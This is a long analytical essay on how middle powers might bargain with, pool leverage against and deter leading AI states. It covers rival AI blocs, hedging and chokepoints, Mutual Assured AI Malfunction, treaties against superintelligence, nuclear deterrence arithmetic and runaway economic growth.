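A leader can also divide a bloc by bargaining with members one at a time. *Naked Exclusion* (1991), by Eric Rasmusen, Mark Ramseyer and John Wiley, analyzes a similar problem in markets. A new competitor often needs a minimum number of customers to cover its costs. The established firm can keep it out by signing exclusive contracts with enough customers that too few remain to support the competitor.

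Suppose five countries plan a joint AI model that needs at least four of them and would be worth $10 billion to each member. The leader can stop the project by signing exclusive deals with two of them. If it pays each of the two $10 billion, it spends $20 billion to stop a project worth $50 billion. It can pay far less by approaching the countries one at a time, as Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston later showed for firms. Suppose everyone knows that stopping the project is worth $25 billion to the leader. If the first country refuses, the leader would still gain by paying two others $10 billion each, so the refusal won't save the project. The first country therefore signs for almost nothing, and so does the second, for the same reason.

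Together, the five countries lose $50 billion if the project fails, twice what the leader gains, so in principle they could outbid it. To do so, they would have to agree quickly on who compensates whom, which the partners in Europe's joint fighter failed to do over a much smaller sum. It would be easier for all five to make binding commitments at the same time, before the leader makes its first offer. The example also leaves out what happens after the project fails. The leader then has less reason to be generous, and a country that expects this will ask for more at the start.

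### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organisation

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, now have rival groupings. The United States launched Pax Silica with a declaration in December 2025. Japan, South Korea, Britain and Singapore were among the first to sign, and the United Arab Emirates and India joined early in 2026. Kerry put the total at 24 governments in July 2026. China's premier proposed the World AI Cooperation Organisation in July 2025, and its founding members signed up in Shanghai about a year later. Fortune's *As the US and China divide the world into AI blocs* (2026), an Associated Press report from late October, counts 29 founding members.

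| | Pax Silica | World AI Cooperation Organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Leading state | United States | China |
| Members | Mostly American allies and partners | Includes Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan |
| Purpose | Secure supply chains for AI, from minerals to data centres | Cooperation on AI and a say in its rules |
| Main attraction | Advanced chips, factories and investment | Influence over standards and closer ties with China |
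| Attitude to the other grouping | Partners should not engage in it substantively | Presents itself as open to all |

Neither grouping is a military alliance, and the Pax Silica declaration is a political statement rather than a treaty. Members that left would lose goodwill and perhaps investment, but they have not merged anything they would have to divide. Both groupings are therefore easier to join than earlier unions were, and probably easier to neglect.

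Kazakhstan belongs to both Pax Silica and the Chinese organisation. Its AI minister went to Washington to join the first in June 2026 and to Shanghai three weeks later to join the second. The country has only about 21 million people, but it has minerals that chipmakers need and cheap electricity for data centres. It has signed a deal involving Nvidia, worth up to $10 billion, for a "data centre valley", and it reported a record $2.8 billion in Chinese direct investment in 2025. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, told the Associated Press that the country was benefiting from both sides but was in a very precarious spot.

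The State Department has since said that countries cannot be trusted partners in Pax Silica "while substantively engaging" in initiatives with a competing vision. This is a demand for exclusivity, but the wording seems deliberately vague. Washington can decide later whether signing a founding document counts as substantive engagement, or only adopting Chinese standards or buying Chinese hardware. The ambiguity lets it keep Kazakhstan's minerals, but it also makes members cautious because none of them knows how far it can go. According to the same Associated Press report, carried in full by Business Standard, Singapore is considering joining the Chinese organisation. Singapore would be a harder case for Washington than Kazakhstan because it is a rich American partner with a busy technology industry.

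China's openness is partly a result of its weaker position. Kyle Chan of Brookings told the Associated Press that China has to court other countries because the United States already has a network of allies. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) argued that China could not realistically restrict exports while it was behind in both chips and models. It also described the United States reserving its best systems for trusted partners while China spreads cheaper ones widely, which is fairly close to what happened a year later. If China took the lead, it might become as selective as the United States. After Lithuania let Taiwan open a representative office in 2021, China blocked Lithuanian goods and pressed other countries' companies to stop using Lithuanian parts.

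A leading power that demands exclusivity can lose partners. Indonesia has nickel and copper, and an economic adviser to its government said it should be able to belong to both camps and choose the better system. If Washington forces such countries to choose, some will choose China. If it does not, its partners may pass technology on or use their American access to bargain with Beijing. These countries have influence because each leading power worries that the other will win them over.

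### Four ways to respond

Chatham House describes four strategies for middle powers: aligning with a leader, hedging between suppliers, specialising in a part of the supply chain, and sharing control with other countries.

The United Arab Emirates is its example of successful alignment. The country had money, energy and a useful location, and it became the first foreign partner in Stargate, the American programme of giant data centres. In return, it gave up its ambition to be fully independent in AI. Its main AI company, G42, had already agreed to remove Huawei equipment to keep American suppliers. For a country that faces a serious threat or lacks engineers, a deal like this is quicker and cheaper than building anything itself. The Emirates could also bargain before becoming dependent, which is the best time to bargain.

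Chatham House advises aligned countries to get written terms on when the patron may suspend access. A contract with a company would have been of little use in June 2026, because the company had to obey its own government. An agreement between governments would be better, but a president who invokes national security could still set it aside. An aligned country's best protection is to keep something the patron needs, such as the site and power supply of a large data centre.

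Hedging suits countries that can afford to run several systems at once. Japan buys Nvidia chips and American cloud services, but it also pays for Japanese-language models for its own administration. A Japanese scholar told the Associated Press that the country would not reject cheaper Chinese models for low-risk uses. Saudi Arabia has a deal for Nvidia chips, and its AI company Humain has built a platform on a Chinese open model. A country that runs models from two suppliers can lose one without a crisis, and each supplier has to offer it better terms. But hedging countries pay for duplicate systems and expertise, and they may make every supplier suspicious.

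Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, makes a more ambitious case for hedging. Neither leading state can inspect the other's AI systems, so each could use testing and certification that both trust. Tran argues that South Korea, Singapore and India can gain influence by providing this service, delaying commitments and siding with different powers on different questions. This strategy depends on both leading states tolerating a go-between. The State Department's statement suggests that Washington's tolerance is limited, though it might make an exception for a country that both sides rely on for inspections.

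The case for specialising begins with the leader's own dependence on others. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. No country can build a leading AI industry without its machines or chips made on them. Winter-Levy thinks this kind of leverage is most useful where AI threatens middle powers most. It also doesn't require a frontier model or a treaty with other middle powers.

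So far the Netherlands has used ASML's position mostly at the leader's request. Under American pressure, the Dutch government stopped the company from sending its most advanced machines to China in 2019 and restricted older types in 2023. Washington had this leverage partly because an ASML subsidiary in San Diego makes the light source. ASML also depends on German mirrors and lasers, so the Dutch do not control the supply of these machines alone. Stopping deliveries to American and Taiwanese factories would also take effect slowly, because the machines already installed would keep printing chips until they needed parts or service, whereas Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 the same evening.

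China has shown that control of a chokepoint can win concessions from the United States. It refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. In October 2025 it announced sweeping export controls on them. Within a month, the two governments agreed to a truce in which China suspended the new controls and Washington suspended a rule extending its own export restrictions to thousands of Chinese-owned subsidiaries. But China can absorb American retaliation far better than the Netherlands, and it doesn't rely on American troops for its defense.

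Using a chokepoint also encourages buyers to find alternatives. Japan invested in an Australian rare-earth producer after China held back supplies in 2010, and has depended less on China since. A middle power therefore gains more from keeping the leader wary of a closure than from actually closing the chokepoint. It can lose such an asset long before anyone understands its value. Chatham House regrets that Britain let Google buy the AI company DeepMind in 2014 for a little over $500 million.

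Sharing is the strategy closest to a bloc. The EU's members run supercomputers together, fund joint research and apply one AI law. Chatham House sees the benefit as defensive, because a leader finds it harder to isolate a country that buys and negotiates as part of a group. It doesn't expect sharing to make Europe a frontier developer. A joint purchasing contract would also prevent separate offers, since the leader would have to sell to all the members or to none. Chatham House thinks sharing works best when members face a common threat, trust one another and can enforce discipline. It suggests that small groups, such as the Nordic or Gulf states, may manage this more easily than the whole EU. However, recent Gulf history gives reason to doubt that the Gulf states trust one another enough.

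Bargaining alone with a leading power can conflict with pooling leverage in a bloc. The more the Netherlands can gain from its control over ASML on its own, the less it needs to share that leverage with Spain. A country with a good private arrangement, such as the Emirates, has a lot to lose by joining a bloc that annoys its patron. The countries with the most to gain from sharing have little to offer a leader, and they would also add the least to the bloc.

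### The junior ally's bet

Some writers think middle powers should not try to balance the United States. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for an American-led democratic coalition in his essay series Situational Awareness (2024). He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to give its owner a decisive military advantage. He compares this to the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed much of Iraq's army in a hundred-hour ground war and lost 292 soldiers. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could matter as much, because AI would greatly speed up military research.

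He argues that democracies should keep a comfortable lead over China so they can pause for safety work at dangerous moments, which a two-month lead would not allow. He says the leader should then offer other countries the peaceful benefits of AI if they give up dangerous uses, much as the United States offered civilian nuclear technology in return for promises not to build bombs. He thinks a treaty between equals would fail because each side could gain too much by breaking out of it.

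Countries that fear China more than the United States have a serious argument for backing an American project over a middle-power one, because splitting democratic resources between the two could help China. Countries with the opposite fear could make the same case for backing Beijing. But the argument assumes that the coalition's members would share ownership of its lead. In June 2026, Washington drew the line at citizenship, which put Canadians and Japanese in the same group as Chinese.

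Researchers who propose that middle powers form a coalition to prevent superintelligence call the junior ally's position the "Vassal's Wager". The ally helps a superpower win and hopes that the winner will respect its sovereignty afterwards. It also has to hope that the superpower can control the AI it builds, although the ally has almost no say in how carefully the superpower builds it.

A middle power's odds of keeping its independence depend on promises that nobody can enforce. Suppose one side is certain to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and a middle power thinks its patron has a 70% chance of winning. It estimates that it has a 60% chance of keeping its independence if it stays neutral, whoever wins, but only a 30% chance if it sides with the patron and the rival wins. It should align only if it sees at least a 73% chance that a victorious patron would respect its independence,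 since 0.7 × 0.73 + 0.3 × 0.3 is about 0.6. The patron can promise to do so, but after it wins it no longer needs the ally's help. This commitment problem gets worse the more complete the victory is.

The best evidence that a dominant power will treat its allies with restraint comes from 1945. The United States had the only atomic bombs and by far the largest economy, yet it did not take over Western Europe. John Ikenberry argued in *After Victory* (2001) that it deliberately tied itself into institutions such as NATO so that weaker states would accept its leadership. But the United States also needed Western Europe against the Soviet Union, so its restraint was never tested without a rival. After a decisive victory in AI, there might be no rival left. An ally that does not want to rely on the winner's goodwill would need guarantees beforehand, such as its own copy of the models or shared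 control of the data centres.

Middle powers that refuse the wager still have to deal with their existing dependence. In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 24 November 2026), Gideon Rachman argues that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. This is a strong objection to any bloc that covers AI alone. Japan might do without an American model, but the United States could respond by raising tariffs or questioning its promise to defend Japan, and no amount of shared computing power would make up for that.

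Rachman wrote five days after the presidents of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen, at a summit some called "Yalta 2.0". At the original Yalta conference, in February 1945, Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin settled much of Poland's future without any Poles present. The Shenzhen summit produced no significant agreement, but Rachman still found it chilling. Kazakhstan and Indonesia can bargain with Washington and Beijing only while the two compete for them. If the two agreed on who may have which models, hedging would lose most of its value, and countries that had relied on it would have no bloc to turn to.

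## What a bloc can threaten

A bloc of middle powers that cannot match a leader's AI can still threaten to hurt the leader. The bloc might want to stop the leader from cutting off a member's access, attacking a member, or building a system that would let it dominate everyone. Whether a threat works depends on how much damage it would do and how likely the leader thinks the bloc is to carry it out.

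Suppose the leader would gain *G* by ignoring a threat, would lose *L* if the bloc carried it out, and believes the bloc would do so with probability *p*. The leader should give way only if *pL* is greater than *G*. If a bloc threatens $200 billion of damage but the leader sees only a 20% chance that it would act, the threat deters only gains of up to $40 billion. If the bloc threatens $60 billion of damage and the leader sees a 90% chance that it would act, the threat deters gains of up to $54 billion. A bloc may therefore do better with a modest threat that it would obviously carry out than with a huge one that would ruin its own members if carried out.

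### Five kinds of threat

| Threat | Cost to the bloc | Would the leader believe it? | Who suffers the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding supplies | Lost exports, and buyers look for other sources | Yes for a short or partial stop, less for a long one | Mainly the members that host the suppliers |
| Closing markets | Worse or dearer services for the bloc's own firms | Fairly, if one body decides for all members | Whichever exporters the leader picks |
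| Sabotage | Low in money, high if the leader finds out | Fairly, for small acts that members can deny | The member that the leader blames, rightly or wrongly |
| Conventional force | Very high | Hardly, against a leader with nuclear weapons | The attacker and states that host its bases |
| Nuclear retaliation | National ruin | Yes, in answer to an attack on the nuclear state's survival; hardly for anything less | The nuclear state and its neighbours |

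If the bloc stopped exports of lithography machines, the Netherlands would lose the revenue and face the retaliation, while Spain would lose almost nothing. Unless the other members promise in advance to compensate the Dutch, the leader has good reason to doubt the threat.

The EU is better organised for closing its market, because its members set trade policy jointly through the EU. A 2023 law, the Anti-Coercion Instrument, lets it respond to economic pressure with tariffs, limits on services and exclusion from public contracts. A qualified majority of governments can approve these measures, so the leader cannot block them by winning over one member. In January 2026 President Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries in the dispute over Greenland, and the EU considered tariffs on €93 billion of American goods. He dropped the threat four days later. By then financial markets had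 fallen and he had talked to NATO's secretary general, so it is hard to tell how much the prospect of European tariffs contributed.

Threats of this size may protect a member's access to AI. They are unlikely to stop a government that expects superintelligence to let its first owner dominate the world, because no plausible tariff would outweigh that gain. Most of the debate about AI deterrence has therefore been about sabotage.

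### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang set out in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that any major power will sabotage a rival's AI project before the rival can turn its lead into permanent dominance, and that since every capable state knows this, it should deter them all from seeking such dominance.

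The clearest case of a project that MAIM should deter is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves and each generation designs the next. Other states would have reason to fear that the state that started the recursion might soon control weapons that nobody could resist, or might lose control of the AI, which could then endanger everyone, including that state's allies. Consumer services such as chatbots would not be targets.

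States would watch one another mainly by spying. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, says that security at most AI companies is remarkably lax and that frontier data centres are too big and hot to put underground easily. Governments might later agree to inspections, with AI systems doing some of the checking.

A state that saw a rival's threatening project would begin with covert sabotage. If that failed, it would turn to open cyberattacks and finally to physical attacks on data centres. Each step would warn the rival and leave it a chance to stop. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar escalation and adds that the arrangement is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can sabotage it.

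Hendrycks and colleagues propose measures to keep this from turning into war. Governments would explain in advance what they would respond to and how, and would learn to distinguish dangerous projects from commercial ones. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people, and avoid protecting their AI sites so heavily that rivals suspected a bid for dominance.

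The name echoes Mutual Assured Destruction, the nuclear balance of the Cold War. That balance deterred by punishment, whereas MAIM deters mostly by denial. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They say it does not depend on retaliation and can work even if the victim never learns who was responsible.

Denial alone is a weak deterrent against a state that expects an enormous gain. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research institute, objected that a state loses essentially the same thing whether it stops its project or a rival wrecks it. Suppose a project costs $100 billion and would be worth $1 trillion if it succeeded. If sabotage works with probability *s*, the expected value of carrying on, in billions of dollars, is 1,000(1 − *s*) − 100, which stays above zero until *s* reaches 90%. If successful sabotage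 also caused another $500 billion of damage, that threshold would fall to 60%. But the extra damage is punishment, which brings back much of the risk of war.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM is useful even if the rival persists, because the rival has to spend money on protection, which leaves less for research, and because ignoring several warnings makes its intentions clear. This is a reasonable case for trying to slow a rival down, but it is a weaker claim than saying that MAIM deters the rival.

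### Where the line is and who can see it

The RAND critics also object that there is no obvious moment to attack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, repeats their warning of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side studies the other's research almost to the point of paranoia. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion can serve as a red line, and that deterrence can work without a precise one. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threat.

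The comparison is only partly convincing, because everyone can see a blackout, whereas AI could take over research gradually. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think the early stages may already have begun, because coding agents do so much of the engineering at AI companies. A government that waits until research is "fully autonomous" may act too late, but if it acts when research is 80% automated, it will look like the aggressor. Governments may also have little time to respond. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks a recursion could take only days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months or years.

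Even a clear line is of little use if nobody can see who has crossed it. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that spies will count chips and data centres but miss better algorithms. American officials said that DeepSeek's R1 model surprised them in January 2025, even though the company publishes its models. Conversely, if China stockpiled chips for an ordinary cloud service, Washington might mistake this for a bid for superintelligence. Arnold adds that a spy who can see how close a country is to superintelligence can probably also steal its work, so that country's government may not tolerate spying that is meant to reassure its rival.

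High stakes make false alarms more likely. Suppose a government thinks that domination by a rival would be ten times as bad as the war it would risk by attacking, and that an attack would succeed. It should then attack once it sees more than a 10% chance that the rival's project would lead to domination. At that level of suspicion, nine out of ten attacks would hit a project that would not have led to domination. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes the related argument against racing that if superintelligence is decisive enough to be worth a race, it is also decisive enough for the loser to risk a war over it.

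Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs could lead to early attacks, but they attribute this danger to the race for superintelligence. They are right that the danger would exist without MAIM. However, an announced policy of sabotage could increase it by giving each side another reason to hide its work and finish quickly. Mazarr notes that whoever reaches superintelligence first might be able to prevent an attack altogether.

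### Whether anyone would strike

Mazarr doubts that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that a saboteur could instead target the supply chain for the best chips, which is fragile enough for a powerful state to block for months or years. That would stop new data centres but leave existing ones running. Physical attack becomes even harder as developers learn to spread training over more sites.

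Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war with another over research that looks harmless. They also think politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make preventive war less likely but leave them unprepared. Still, they say, leaders might risk war if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way, as Kennedy did over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, likewise doubt that governments would have the foresight to act. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies and cyber commands routinely prepare for such things. They do, but a president may still refuse to approve an operation they have prepared.

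The sharpest disagreement is over whether states should protect their data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja think heavy protection looks like preparation for a bid for dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who favour deterrence over racing in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), warn that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain. Mazarr, by contrast, argues that the Cold War stayed cold because neither side could disarm the other, so he wants AI systems that could survive an attack, along with promises not to attack. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (2026), the RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller also propose making the AI industry more resilient, so that an attack on it would achieve little.

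Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, so that no single moment would give one state mastery over the rest. If so, MAIM has no clear trigger and is less necessary. If recursive AI improvement could instead carry one state far ahead within months, resilience might not be enough, and the case for sabotage would be stronger. No government can know which of these paths it faces until late in the process.

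One advantage of resilience for middle powers is that they can build it without having to persuade Washington or Beijing that they are willing to start a war. Japan, for example, can keep a second supplier and repair its power grid's software.

### Who acts when several states can

Most of the argument about MAIM concerns two superpowers. In principle it could include other states, since Hendrycks and colleagues think a project is in danger if any capable rival objects to it. But adding enforcers may not add much deterrence, because each would rather let another state act and face the retaliation, while all of them share the benefit.

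Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose *n* equal states would each gain *V* if any of them stopped a dangerous project, and any state that acts loses *C*. A state that acts gets *V* − *C*. A state that waits gets *V* unless all the others wait too. If each of the others waits with probability *q*, waiting is worth *V*(1 − *q*^(*n*−1)) on average. The two choices are equally good when *q*^(*n*−1) = *C*/*V*, and the chance that nobody acts is then (*C*/*V*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)). If *C* is half of *V*, nobody acts 25% of the time with two states and 44% of the time with six.

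More enforcers also make mistaken attacks more likely. Suppose each state has a 2% chance in any given year of wrongly attacking a harmless project, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* states does so that year is 1 − 0.98^*n*.

| States able to act alone | Nobody acts against a real danger | At least one wrongful attack in a year | At least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
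| 1 | 0% | 2% | 18% |
| 2 | 25% | 4% | 33% |
| 6 | 44% | 11% | 70% |

The 2% is only an illustration, and real errors would not be independent. If six allies relied on the same intelligence and always made the same mistakes, the yearly figure would fall back to 2%. The volunteers' figures also assume equal states that cannot talk to one another, whereas allies can agree on who acts and how to share the burden.

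Without such an agreement, the volunteer will probably be the most frightened state, or the one with the least to lose. In June 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor. Iran had damaged the reactor in a raid the year before, and few governments wanted Saddam Hussein to have a bomb. The United Nations Security Council still condemned Israel unanimously. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied the Iraqi programme, found that the attack led Iraq to start a secret and more determined effort to build nuclear weapons.

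Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the general danger in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). If several well-meaning parties can each take a step alone, the one that most overestimates the step's value decides for all of them. In a bloc where any member may attack, the most alarmed member therefore decides whether an attack happens, and the leader may respond without working out which member was responsible.

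### How often allies keep their promises

A joint threat can solve part of this problem, but only if the leader expects members to honour it. Political scientists have counted how often allies kept their promises once a war began, and their results differ widely.

| Study | Period | Promises kept |
|---|---|---|
| Sabrosky (1980) | 1816–1965 | 27% |
| Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000) | 1816–1944 | About 75% |
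| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018) | 1816–2003 | About 50% |
| The same, before 1945 | 1816–1944 | 66% |
| The same, after 1945 | 1945–2003 | 22% |

Alan Sabrosky looked at whether allies fought alongside a partner at war. Brett Ashley Leeds, Andrew Long and Sara McLaughlin Mitchell read the treaties and counted only wars that triggered a specific promise. When Austria-Hungary attacked Serbia in 1914, for instance, Italy stayed out, but their alliance was defensive and didn't oblige Italy to join an attack. Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann applied a similar method to newer data and a longer period, which added the years after 1945, when allies had a poor record of keeping their promises.

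Such counts still require judgement. During the Falklands War of 1982, Argentina appealed to the Rio Treaty, a pact for the defence of the Americas, but the United States, which had signed it, helped Britain. It is debatable whether the United States broke a promise, because the treaty covers attacks on members and Argentina had invaded the islands first.

These figures disproportionately reflect doubtful promises, because attackers tend to avoid countries whose allies look dependable. They therefore don't measure the chance that a typical alliance would hold. NATO's success in Europe during the Cold War isn't counted, for example, because the Soviet Union never attacked a member. The figures are more useful as a warning about promises that a leader already doubts.

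Suppose six states promise to act together, and one calls on the other five to act. If each of the five independently has a 50% chance of responding, two or three will respond on average, but all five will do so only 3% of the time. If each has a 75% chance, all five will respond 24% of the time. A bloc should therefore choose threats that still work if half its members stay out. That rules out a plan that needs every member's airfields, but it can allow export controls if the main suppliers take part.

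### An agreement against superintelligence

A treaty proposed by the researchers who coined the term "Vassal's Wager" would let middle powers make joint threats to stop anyone, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. As a non-member's research became more dangerous, the penalties would rise from tighter export controls to sanctions, embargoes and complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could treat the research as an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

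The design deals sensibly with the volunteer's dilemma. The treaty fixes the penalty for each breach in advance, and all members impose it at the same time, so no country has to go first and the leader cannot easily single one out. The treaty would take effect only when its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. Until then, a country could sign without spending resources on a hopeless effort, and the leader would have less reason to punish it.

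The population requirement is hard to meet without India. ECFR's seven candidates for a capability club have about a third of the world's output and 27% of its people, but most of those people are in India. The other six have only about 9% of the world's people and would need roughly another 880 million to meet the requirement, about as many as Indonesia, Brazil, Nigeria and Mexico have together. India has joined Pax Silica and prefers not to commit to one side, so it could demand large concessions from both.

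A ban on the leader's AI services would also first hurt the bloc's own hospitals, banks and programmers. The leader would lose customers but keep its research. The proposal acknowledges that a superpower close to superintelligence might accept even complete isolation for a chance of total victory. The threat is therefore strongest early, when few governments think it is necessary.

MIRI is more optimistic about partial membership. In a post on LessWrong, its governance team argues that a coalition can deter and detect violations elsewhere if it controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. That is plausible for a coalition that includes the United States. The middle powers control some essential machines and materials, but most of the chips already in use are in American data centres. The middle-power treaty is meant to work with a verification system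 like the one in MIRI's draft agreement. MIRI's *Summary* of that draft puts sanctions first and allows narrow cyber or military operations only if other methods fail.

The claim of self-defence is the least credible part of the treaty. International law permits force in response to an armed attack, and some lawyers would extend this to an imminent one. A training run that might produce a dangerous system is further from an actual or imminent attack than Iraq's reactor was. Members could write a broader right into the treaty, but a non-member would not have agreed to it and could respond to a strike with nuclear weapons.

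### Shared data centres with many off-switches

Another proposal, for multi-sovereign deterrence, would put most of the world's frontier compute in a few remote sites under an international body. The body would at first be structured like the European Coal and Steel Community, with a strong executive that governments could restrain. It would develop advanced AI and monitor how members used it. It could punish a violation by reducing a member's access to models and, in serious cases, to compute.

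Member states would have their own means of stopping the international agency or one another. A minority of perhaps 30% could switch off chips remotely. If that failed, a state with the necessary forces could attack a site by itself. Both measures are meant to ensure that no single government or captured agency could protect a dangerous project.

The collective switch is much less likely to be triggered by error than separate national threats. In a bloc of six, a 30% threshold means that two members must act. If each has a 2% chance per year of wrongly wanting to act, the chance that at least two do so in the same year is about 0.6%, compared with 11% if any one could act alone. The drawback is that two members must also be willing to act in a real emergency. If each has only a 20% chance of responding to one, at least one responds 74% of the time, but at least two respond only 34% of the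 time. A minority could also use the switch to extort concessions unrelated to safety.

The right of unilateral attack undoes some of this benefit. A member that cannot find a partner for the switch can still launch missiles, so each state with suitable forces could still attack by mistake on its own, and in the most destructive way.

A larger difficulty is that the United States, as the leader, would have to join. Without it, the common body could control at most about 28% of the world's AI compute, even with China inside it, and members could switch off only one another's chips. By contrast, when France and West Germany pooled their coal and steel, each controlled something the other wanted and neither was far ahead.

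The proposal is to press the leader into joining. European governments would announce deliberately vague thresholds for intervention, strengthen their nuclear forces, and use trade measures and sabotage before anything more severe. Its author argues that a limited missile strike need not lead to nuclear war, because Ukraine has hit targets deep inside Russia without provoking one. But Ukraine was already defending itself against an invasion, whereas a French missile strike on a data centre in Texas would be the first attack, and on an ally. The author is unsure whether the whole approach would do more good than harm.

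### Whether AI could disarm a nuclear state

A much weaker state can still deter the leading state only by threatening to use nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja fear that a state with sole control of superintelligence could remove even this deterrent. It might find and destroy its rivals' weapons before launch, disable the systems their leaders use to give orders, or shoot down the missiles that survived.

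In *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025), Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani judge all three unlikely to succeed. AI can search sensor data faster, but it can't find a submarine whose signals no sensor picks up. Defenders can move, hide, build decoys and use AI themselves. Missile defence has to cope with cheap decoys and large salvos, and its interceptors still have to be manufactured and deployed. An attacker also can't rehearse the full attack against a real opponent, and even a small failure could lead to the destruction of several of its cities.

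Even a very high chance of destroying each launcher can leave an attacker unlikely to destroy them all. If a state has 100 mobile launchers and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, it has only a 37% chance of destroying all of them. In practice the chances may not be independent, because a breakthrough that revealed one launcher might reveal them all.

James Fearon reaches a similar conclusion in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). According to Rendall and colleagues, he thinks countermeasures could thwart a disarming attack even by a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues are less sure, and suggest that we may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. That is a fair reason for modesty about the distant future, but it doesn't help a government decide what to build. For the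 next several years, the physical obstacles seem to be a better guide.

A state that thought its missiles might soon be vulnerable could delegate the decision to launch, or plan to fire on the first warning of attack, even if the missiles were actually safe. Either step would make the state harder to disarm, but also more likely to start a nuclear war by accident.

### What French and British forces could cover

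Among ECFR's candidates for a club, only France, Britain and India have nuclear weapons. India's are meant to deter China and Pakistan, so a bloc's nuclear deterrence would mostly depend on the two European arsenals. France has about 290 warheads and Britain about 225, according to 2025 estimates, compared with roughly 3,700 in the American stockpile and 600 in China's. The size of an arsenal matters less than whether enough of it would survive an attack. France and Britain each keep at least one submarine at sea at all times, and a single submarine carries enough warheads to destroy many cities.

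Two fleets are harder to eliminate than one. If an attacker had a 90% chance of sinking each submarine on patrol, at least one of the two would survive 19% of the time, compared with 10% if there were only one. This again assumes that no single discovery would expose both. A second submarine at sea, or French missiles on land vehicles, would give some protection against surprises.

These forces can credibly deter an invasion of France or Britain, or a nuclear attack on either, but they protect other countries less reliably. De Gaulle doubted in 1961 that the United States would trade New York for Paris, and a Polish government has to wonder whether France would trade Paris for Warsaw. France has long said that its vital interests have a European dimension, and Britain assigns its submarines to the defence of NATO. In July 2025 the two countries declared that any extreme threat to Europe would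 prompt a response from both. These commitments cover Canada only through NATO, and they do not cover Japan, South Korea or Australia.

What a bloc can threaten also depends on who the leader is. Britain can fire its missiles without American permission, but it draws them from a pool that the United States maintains. A British commission on Trident concluded in 2014 that if American cooperation ended completely, the British force would probably last for months rather than years. This dependence hardly matters against China or Russia, but in a long dispute with the United States, the bloc might have only the French force to count on.

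Even the French nuclear force cannot deter most of what a leader in AI is likely to do. Nobody would believe a threat to destroy Seattle because an American company had suspended a model, or to destroy Shanghai because hackers had broken into a ministry in Rome. A leader can stop chip exports, withdraw its models and split members from the bloc one by one without an armed attack that would give France a reason to consider nuclear war. In those cases the bloc has to rely on threats to restrict access to its markets and supplies.

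## Whether a growing lead outruns the bloc

A bloc can threaten to close its markets or withhold supplies only while the leader needs them. If AI made the leader's economy grow faster and faster, both threats would weaken, and the bloc's share of world power would shrink even if its members stayed loyal.

### Growth that feeds on itself

Tom Davidson of the think tank Forethought argues in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that the country ahead in AI could come to dominate the others without attacking anyone. Modern economies have grown roughly exponentially, so a country eight times the size of another stays eight times the size if both grow at the same rate. Davidson expects this to change once AI and robots can do nearly all work. A country could then turn its output into more workers by building chips and robots, which would produce more output. The larger the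 economy, the faster it would grow. He notes that most economists do not expect AI to accelerate growth this much.

Suppose an economy of size *Y* grows at a rate of 0.1*Y* per period, so that doubling its size also doubles its growth rate. Its size at time *t* is then

*Y*(*t*) = 1/(1/*Y*₀ − 0.1*t*)

where *Y*₀ is its starting size. The leader starts at 1 and four bloc members start at 0.2 each.

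| Time | Leader | Bloc, fully pooled | Four separate members, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.3 | 0.89 |
| 9 | 10 | 2.9 | 0.98 |

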